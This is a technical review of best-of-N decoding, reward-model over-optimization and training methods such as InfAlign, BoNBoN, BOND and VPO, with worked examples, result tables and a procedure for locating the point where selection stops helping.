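*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how well any method can do with an imperfect reward model. The answer depends on ε², the reward model's average squared error on responses from the sampled model, and C, which measures how poorly the sampled model covers good responses. For a policy that writes good responses, C is the average, over that policy's responses, of its probability for each response divided by the sampled model's probability.

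For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the good policy by at most

C/N + √(N · ε²)

More samples make it easier to find a good response, which reduces the first term, but they also make it more likely that the reward model will overrate a bad one, which increases the second. With C = 10 and ε² = 0.0001, both terms are 0.1 at N = 100. At N = 10,000, the first is 0.001, but the second is 1, the whole range of the reward. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall much below √(C · ε²), which is about 0.03 here. Best-of-N cannot reach that limit in general, even with the best N.

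When reward-guided decoding is added to a DPO model, the responses are sampled from that model, so DPO changes both C and the reward's squared error, ε². In the example with invented sources, DPO makes good answers more common, so C falls from 3.6 to 2.0 for a policy that writes only good answers. But DPO also makes the response that reward 1 scores too highly more common, which raises reward 1's squared error from 0.16 to 0.77. The limit √(C · ε²) therefore worsens from 0.76 to 1.25. With reward 2, the limit improves to 0.17 because DPO has nearly eliminated the padding that reward 2 scores too highly.

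Huang and colleagues' own method, InferenceTimePessimism, aims for the probabilities

π(y) = π_sampled(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/b)

where b sets the degree of caution and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The factor grows in a straight line with the reward instead of exponentially, so one very high score has less influence. The algorithm estimates λ from N samples and then accepts one of them at random, with chances proportional to the factor. With a suitable b it achieves the best possible guarantee, and extra samples cannot push it below that guarantee.

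In the invented-source example, applying the formula to the DPO model with reward 1 and b = 1 gives an average proxy reward of 0.93, almost as high as the 0.95 from repeating the exponential. The true quality is 0.47, compared with 0.29 from repeating the exponential, and is slightly better than the DPO model's own 0.40.

The experiments compare this method with best-of-8,192. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy with each of four reward models of increasing size, relative to a single response from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model.

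| | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma (2B) | Llama (3B) | ArmoRM (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM8K, best-of-8,192** | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| **GSM8K, pessimism** | +0.9 | +5.6 | +12.0 | +12.4 |
| **MATH, best-of-8,192** | +3.3 | +15.4 | +41.7 | +21.7 |
| **MATH, pessimism** | +3.4 | +18.4 | +41.5 | +26.7 |

Pessimism helped mainly where best-of-N had gone wrong, and many of the differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also gives pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues used the best b they found but kept N at 8,192. A smaller N might have removed much of the gap.

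Microsoft trained the released Phi-3-Mini with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so these figures are probably direct evidence of how adding selection affects a DPO model. The weakest reward model worsened its performance on school mathematics, while the two largest improved it by 12–13%. Using a different reward for the second stage is therefore not enough if that reward is inaccurate.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, partly defend best-of-N. They measure success by win rate instead of average reward, and the reward model's error by how often it misranks pairs of responses sampled from the language model. On these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N matches the best guarantee any method can achieve, up to a logarithmic factor.

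The results differ because Huang and colleagues' hardest cases depend on rare responses with very large scoring errors. Such responses can greatly change the average reward but affect only a few comparisons. Win rate seems the better measure for ordinary chat, where people compare answers and nobody observes a true numerical reward. Average reward is more appropriate when a few terrible answers matter more than many slightly better ones. The two measures agree for problems whose answers are either right or wrong, which may explain why pessimism helped so little in mathematics.

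Sriraman and Block's main result applies to the win rate against the sampled model itself. Against another opponent, the error term grows with the largest ratio of the opponent's probability for a response to the sampled model's. In a benchmark such as AlpacaEval, the opponent is a different language model, so that ratio could be enormous, making the guarantee weak.

Their defense also applies only to a well-chosen N, since best-of-N still over-optimizes when N is too large. As a simple alternative, they propose keeping the top 1/M of the samples and returning one of them at random. With 64 samples and M = 16, for instance, the decoder picks one of the best four. With M fixed, more samples make the cutoff more precise without making the selection stricter.

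In the invented-source example with many samples, choosing from the top half of the DPO model's responses by reward 1 gives a true quality of 0.71, and choosing from the top quarter gives 0.42, while best-of-N would approach −2. The developer still has to choose M. Sriraman and Block support the method with proofs rather than experiments.

Apart from the Phi-3-Mini results, the evidence for these remedies comes mostly from models without preference tuning. Coste and colleagues, Jinnai and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues all sampled from such models in their best-of-N tests. Jinnai and colleagues also used their method to choose DPO training pairs. The resulting models scored higher on the gold reward than models trained on pairs from ordinary best-of-N, but the team did not rerank the DPO models' answers.

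### Finding the turning point

A developer can look for over-optimization before adding a second stage, using a judge that played no part in training or selection:

1. Draw a large number of responses, such as 64, from the DPO model for each of several hundred new prompts.
2. Score every response with both the selecting reward model and the held-out judge.
3. For each n from 1 to 64, calculate the judge's average score for the response that best-of-n would return.
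4. Choose an n no higher than the peak, and confirm the gain over n = 1 with human raters on a fresh set of prompts.

Step 3 needs no further sampling. If the N responses to a prompt are in order from lowest to highest proxy reward, the one in position i wins a random group of n with probability

(number of ways to choose n − 1 from i − 1) / (number of ways to choose n from N)

For example, suppose the proxy ranks four responses from best to worst, and the judge scores them 0.4, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 in that order. The judge's average score is 0.50 for n = 1, 0.58 for n = 2, 0.53 for n = 3 and 0.40 for n = 4. The proxy reward rises throughout, but the judge's score peaks at n = 2. A real test would average such curves over all the prompts.

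The fresh prompts in step 4 matter because picking the n with the highest judged score also favors the judge's errors. The human check matters because a judge can lose accuracy on a tuned model. Nakano and colleagues trained a second reward model on separate data and found that it predicted human preferences well for best-of-N on the imitation-trained model. They limited this conclusion to models that had not gone through reinforcement learning against a reward model, and a judge validated on the reference model may not be as reliable after DPO.

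The developer can run the same test on the reference model for comparison. In the invented-source example, true quality peaks at n = 7 for the reference model but at n = 2 for the DPO model. An earlier peak after DPO suggests that training has already made the mistakes that the selecting reward model scores too highly more common. The developer should repeat the test after any change to β, the training data or the reward model, since each can move the peak. If the judge's score falls as soon as n exceeds 1, the DPO model produces better responses without that reward model.

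## Tuning a model for the decoder that will follow

The remedies for over-optimization mostly fit the decoder to an existing model. A developer who knows in advance that best-of-N will choose the answers can also train the model for that decoder. The usual training objective does not account for the decoder, because its reward and KL penalty both apply to a single response.

### A steady model and a varied one

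Suppose that one model always writes an answer worth 6. Another writes an answer worth 9 on 30% of its attempts and an answer worth 4 on the rest, for an average of 5.5. With a scorer that always finds the best sample, the average rewards are:

| | One response | Best-of-2 | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steady model** | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| **Varied model** | 5.50 | 6.55 | 7.80 | 8.98 |

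The steady model is better only when the user sees a single sample; with two or more to choose from, the varied model is better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge comparing single answers would prefer the steady model's answer 63% of the time, so using a benchmark of single answers to choose a model for best-of-N would lead to the wrong choice.

The varied model's advantage depends on how often the scorer identifies the best sample. If the scorer picks at random the rest of the time, it has to identify the best sample at least 48% of the time for the varied model to do better at N = 2, but only 22% of the time at N = 4.

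### What InfAlign optimizes

In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) train for the inference-time win rate, the share of comparisons that the tuned model wins against the reference model when both use the same decoder, such as best-of-4. In the four-cell test, this win rate compares S_both with S_dec, so it measures what tuning adds to a system that already uses best-of-N rather than the stacking gain.

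Their method replaces the raw reward with a calibrated reward, C(x, y). This is the probability that response y outscores a random response from the reference model, with ties counting as half. A response that beats 90% of the reference model's responses has a calibrated reward of 0.9, whatever scale the reward model uses. If there are no ties, the reference model's calibrated rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

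Ranks also give a simple formula for best-of-N. If C now compares y with other responses from the sampled model π, the probability of returning y is

N · π(y|x) · C(x, y)^(N−1)

Best-of-N returns y when any one of the N samples is y and the other N − 1 all score lower. For N = 4, this selection halves the probability of a median-scoring response and makes a response at the 90th percentile 2.9 times as likely. Improving a response that best-of-N will probably discard therefore does almost nothing for the final output.

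To put this into training, Balashankar and colleagues prove that some transformed reward R makes the ordinary KL-regularized objective produce the best model for any given decoder. The existence proof is short: take the best model π* and set R to β log(π*/π_ref), the same expression as DPO's implicit reward. The more useful result is that R must equal the rate at which the inference-time win rate rises with a response's probability. For a response with calibrated reward u under best-of-N, this gives

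R(u) = −N² · ∫ F(v)^(N−1) · v^(N−1) dv, with v running from u to 1

where F(v) is the share of the tuned model's responses with a calibrated reward of at most v. The slope of R shows how much a small improvement in rank is worth. At N = 1, the slope is 1 everywhere, so every improvement counts equally. At N = 4, before training has changed the model, the slope is 16u⁶, which is 0.25 at the median and 8.5 at the 90th percentile.

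R depends on the tuned model through F, and the tuned model depends on R, so Balashankar and colleagues solve for both iteratively. They can do this on a toy model because, for decoders that depend only on ranks, the win rate and KL divergence don't depend on the choice of language model or reward model (again assuming no ties). They found that a simpler function, exp(tu), works almost as well as the exact solution, with t = 5 for best-of-2 and t = 10 for best-of-4. At t = 10, moving from the 90th percentile to the top adds 55 times as much reward as moving from the 50th percentile to the 60th.

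The same theory shows that the advantage doesn't have to come from moving further from the reference model. For example, we can compare a model that perfectly imitates best-of-4 on the reference model with one that draws 55% of its answers from the reference model's top tenth and 45% from the rest.

| | KL divergence from the reference model | Win rate, one response each | Win rate, best-of-4 each |
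|---|---|---|---|
| **Imitates best-of-4** | 0.64 | 80% | 80% |
| **Favors the top tenth** | 0.63 | 72.5% | 86% |

The second model writes more poor answers, but best-of-4 rarely returns them.

### Training and results

The practical version of InfAlign has three steps:

1. Calibrate. For each training prompt, draw 100 responses from the reference model and score them with the reward model. The calibrated reward of any new response is the share of these 100 that it beats.
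2. Transform. Apply exp(tu), with t chosen for the decoder's N.
3. Train. Run ordinary RLHF with the transformed reward, using PPO.

The estimate in the first step is coarse for the best responses, where the method most needs precision. Every response that beats all 100 samples gets a calibrated reward of 1, so training cannot distinguish a response in the top 1% from one in the top 0.1%. This probably matters little for best-of-4, but it could limit a model intended for best-of-100.

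The experiments used PaLM-2 S for both the reference model and the reward model. The judge was PaLM-2 M, a larger model that agreed with human preference labels about 77% of the time. The judge was trained on the same data sets as the reward model, so the two may share some errors.

With N = 4, InfAlign's win rate was up to 3% higher than the best baseline's on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summarizing Reddit posts. These are the largest gaps on curves of win rate against KL divergence, so a developer should expect smaller gains at a typical setting. The baselines were PPO with the ordinary reward, IPO, and two methods that imitate best-of-N, BoNBoN and BOND.

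Choosing t by calculation also worked on the real models. On helpfulness, t = 5 did better for best-of-2 and t = 10 for best-of-4, and both values beat the baselines at N = 2, 4 and 32. The gains on both tasks were larger at N = 32 than at N = 4, as expected if the mismatch grows with N. The lower tail matters when an attacker samples repeatedly and keeps the most harmful answer. A transformation that stresses this tail instead raised the win rate on harmlessness by up to 5%.

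Part of InfAlign's advantage may come from calibration alone. With calibration but no decoder or further transformation, it beat the baselines on helpfulness and harmlessness and matched them on summarization. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, was about as good as InfAlign on single responses but worse with best-of-4, which suggests that the transformation matters too.

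The baselines include IPO but not DPO, a related method with a different ideal solution. IPO's ideal solution weights responses by exp(C/β), so every improvement in rank has the same value. DPO's uses exp(r/β), so the value of an improvement in rank depends on how the raw rewards are distributed. If they are normally distributed, reward rises about 2.3 times as fast with rank at the 90th percentile as at the median. Ideal DPO would then already favor the upper tail somewhat, though far less than exp(10u) does, and InfAlign's lead over DPO might be smaller than its lead over IPO.

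### Imitating best-of-N

BoNBoN and BOND, both from 2024, move the decoder's gain into the weights, so that the developer can stop paying for the extra samples.

BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, draws n responses per prompt from the reference model and keeps the best and the worst. One part of its loss trains the model to reproduce the best response. The other is an IPO loss that pushes the log-ratio of the best response above that of the worst by

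(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

This is the average gap that a perfect imitator of best-of-n would have, about 18.1 for n = 8, which leaves no β to choose. Gui and colleagues found that each part does worse alone. Imitating only the best responses hardly improved the model, while the IPO loss could lower the probability of both responses and shift that probability to very long ones.

They tested BoNBoN on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. At n = 8, its win rate against the reference model was around 85% on dialogue, close to the 89% that perfect imitation would give. Even when trained on the same best and worst responses, DPO and IPO reached similar win rates only by moving much further from the reference model, in some cases nearly doubling response length. However, the reward model that labeled the training data also judged the results, so the experiment tests imitation and cannot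 detect over-optimization.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains on fresh samples throughout. Its loss combines two KL divergences between the model and the best-of-N distribution. One penalizes the model for missing answers that best-of-N would return, and the other for writing answers that best-of-N would seldom return. Google used a version of BOND to tune several of its open models, including Gemma 1.1. BoNBoN also remains in use, and *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) tests it alongside DPO for code generation.

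Training a model to imitate best-of-N and preparing it for best-of-N require nearly opposite rewards. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-N is the exact optimum for a reward of log C with β = 1/(N − 1), apart from a correction for ties. The logarithm's slope is 10 at the 10th percentile but only 1.1 at the 90th, so this reward mainly teaches the model to avoid bad answers. The practical version of BOND is even more one-sided, because it compares each response with two others and penalizes it only if it scores below both. This makes sense if the model will generate only one sample. If best-of-N follows, the decoder already removes most bad answers, so much of the training is redundant.

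### What a second round of best-of-N adds

If a model perfectly imitates best-of-N sampling, applying best-of-N to it again multiplies the sample counts, so best-of-4 on a perfect imitator of best-of-4 is equivalent to best-of-16 on the reference model. If the reference model's rewards are normally distributed, the first round raises the mean reward by 1.03 of their standard deviations and the second adds 0.74.

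BOND uses this relation during training by repeatedly teaching the model to imitate best-of-2 sampling from a slowly updated copy of itself. Each round would double the effective N if the imitation were perfect. In summarization tests, the reward kept rising with this repeated version but leveled off with versions that imitated best-of-N with N fixed at 4, 8 or 16.

The same multiplication makes over-optimization easy to overlook. Ten ideal rounds of doubling amount to best-of-1,024. Adding best-of-16 with the same reward model brings the total to best-of-16,384, and few reward models would stay reliable under that much selection. Sessa and colleagues suspect that relying on ranks makes their reward harder to exploit. Ranks prevent one very large score from dominating, but they don't help if the reward model ranks a bad answer first.

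Neither study applied best-of-N to its tuned models. The InfAlign experiments did, with both methods as baselines, and training for best-of-4 worked better than imitating best-of-N and then sampling four times. A developer who can draw only one sample per answer should prefer imitation, while one who will certainly draw several has some reason to prefer InfAlign.

### Training on the selected answer

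InfAlign changes only the reward used in training. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) instead includes best-of-N sampling in the training loop. The model writes N answers, a verifier picks one, and reinforcement learning updates the model based on the result for that answer.

For problems with right and wrong answers, they derive how much each problem should count. If the model fails a fraction p of its attempts, one version of the method weights its correct answers by

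N · p^(N−1) · (1 − p) / (1 − p^N)

At N = 1, every problem has a weight of 1. At N = 4, the weight is 0.85 for a problem the model fails 90% of the time and 0.004 for one it fails 10% of the time. The model will almost certainly solve the easier problem within four attempts anyway, so training concentrates on the harder one.

They tested several versions on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. In the table, pass@N is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among N samples, which is the score best-of-N would get with a perfect verifier.

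| | Before | After training for best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics, best-of-32 with a learned verifier** | 26.8% | 30.8% |
| **Mathematics, pass@32** | 60.0% | 67.0% |
| **Programming, pass@16** | 61.6% | 67.1% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains for a single good answer, lowered pass@16 in programming to 59.8% and slightly lowered pass@32 in mathematics. A perfect selector would therefore find a correct answer less often.

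The first two rows come from different versions of the method. Training with the learned verifier gave the best result when that verifier also chose the answers, but it didn't significantly improve pass@32. The training probably taught the model to write answers that this verifier judges correctly. It also raised single-answer accuracy from 22% to 26%, about as much as it raised best-of-32, so the gain isn't specific to best-of-N. Balashankar and colleagues point out that the method has no KL penalty, which makes it less suitable for preference tuning, where the model has to keep its other abilities.

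### Training for varied answers

A more recent approach trains directly for variety that a selector can use. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks whose reward has several components, such as the individual tests a program has to pass. The model writes three answers in one output, so it can see its earlier answers and try something different. The training program then draws random sets of weights for the components, finds the highest-scoring answer under each set, and averages those scores.

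With two components, for example, the better answer from a pair scoring (1, 0) and (0, 1) averages 0.75 under random weights, while two answers that both score (0.6, 0.6) average 0.6. Under fixed equal weights, the second pair scores higher, 0.6 to 0.5.

The method, VPO, also beat ordinary training when the evaluation used fixed weights. The table shows the average reward of the best of k samples on a maze task and on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining information from several paragraphs. The Max@k row shows results for a method that trains directly for the best of k samples under one fixed reward.

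| | MuSiQue, k = 3 | MuSiQue, k = 30 | Maze, k = 3 | Maze, k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 0.310 | 0.423 | 0.341 | 0.714 |
| **GRPO** | 0.711 | 0.728 | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| **Max@k** | 0.757 | 0.802 | 0.526 | 0.577 |
| **VPO** | 0.742 | 0.832 | 0.512 | 0.593 |

On the maze task, GRPO gained nothing from 27 extra samples. With 30 samples, the untrained model beat every trained one, so even training for variety removed some useful answers. On programming problems, GRPO beat VPO with a single attempt, but VPO overtook it as the number of attempts grew, as in the example of the steady and varied models.

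These results may not carry over to preference tuning. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also tried VPO on UltraFeedback, using five scores from one reward model as the components. The same answer nearly always ranked best on all five scores, so the model had few trade-offs to explore, and VPO matched or underperformed the ordinary methods.

### Adapting DPO itself

The most direct way to change DPO is to change its training pairs. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) made each pair from the best and worst of n responses and raised n from 5 to 200. The tuned models mostly stagnated or got worse on AlpacaEval 2.0, even though more samples should give better chosen responses. The problem was the choice of rejected response. Pairs that used the worst one gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, a sign of overfitting.

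Choosing a rejected response about two standard deviations below the average reward worked better, raising Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate to 48.18%, about 3 points above the usual method. In practice, the recipe uses the best of all n responses as chosen and the worst of five random ones as rejected. If rewards are normally distributed, the worst of five averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so avoiding the very lowest rewards may matter more than matching an exact distance from the mean. Xiao and colleagues measured single answers, so it is unclear whether their recipe helps or hurts a model used with best-of-N.

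Other variants are meant to preserve diversity. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes the drop in diversity under DPO to its form of KL penalty, which favors concentrating on a few good responses. f-DPO replaces the KL divergence with other measures of divergence, and another variant controls diversity separately from closeness to the reference model.

More diversity is useful only if it includes different approaches to the task. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) argues from theory that DPO evens out the probabilities of the preferred solutions but does not favor conceptually different ones. *Learning How to Cube* (2026) tests the value of such differences on models and other heuristics that split hard logic problems into parts. Heuristics whose first decision varied more between runs gained more from extra attempts. Across 13 heuristics, the correlation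 between agreement on the first decision and this gain was −0.83. Supervised fine-tuning increased this variety, but DPO did not. When DPO followed fine-tuning, successful and failed runs still usually diverged at the first decision, so DPO had not erased the variety.

InfAlign's theory also suggests a way to prepare a model for best-of-N with the ordinary DPO loss. InfAlign puts its transformed reward R into the same KL-regularized objective that DPO solves when labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. A developer could compute a suitably scaled R for pairs of sampled responses and label y₁ as chosen with probability σ(R(y₁) − R(y₂)). Pairs near the top of the ranking would get consistent labels, and pairs in the lower half would get nearly random ones. DPO would learn to separate excellent answers from good ones and largely ignore the difference between poor and mediocre ones. Most machine-labeled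 data sets always mark the higher-scoring response as chosen, which removes this difference between the top and lower pairs. Balashankar and colleagues trained only with PPO, so it is still unknown whether DPO could learn such a target from a realistic number of pairs.
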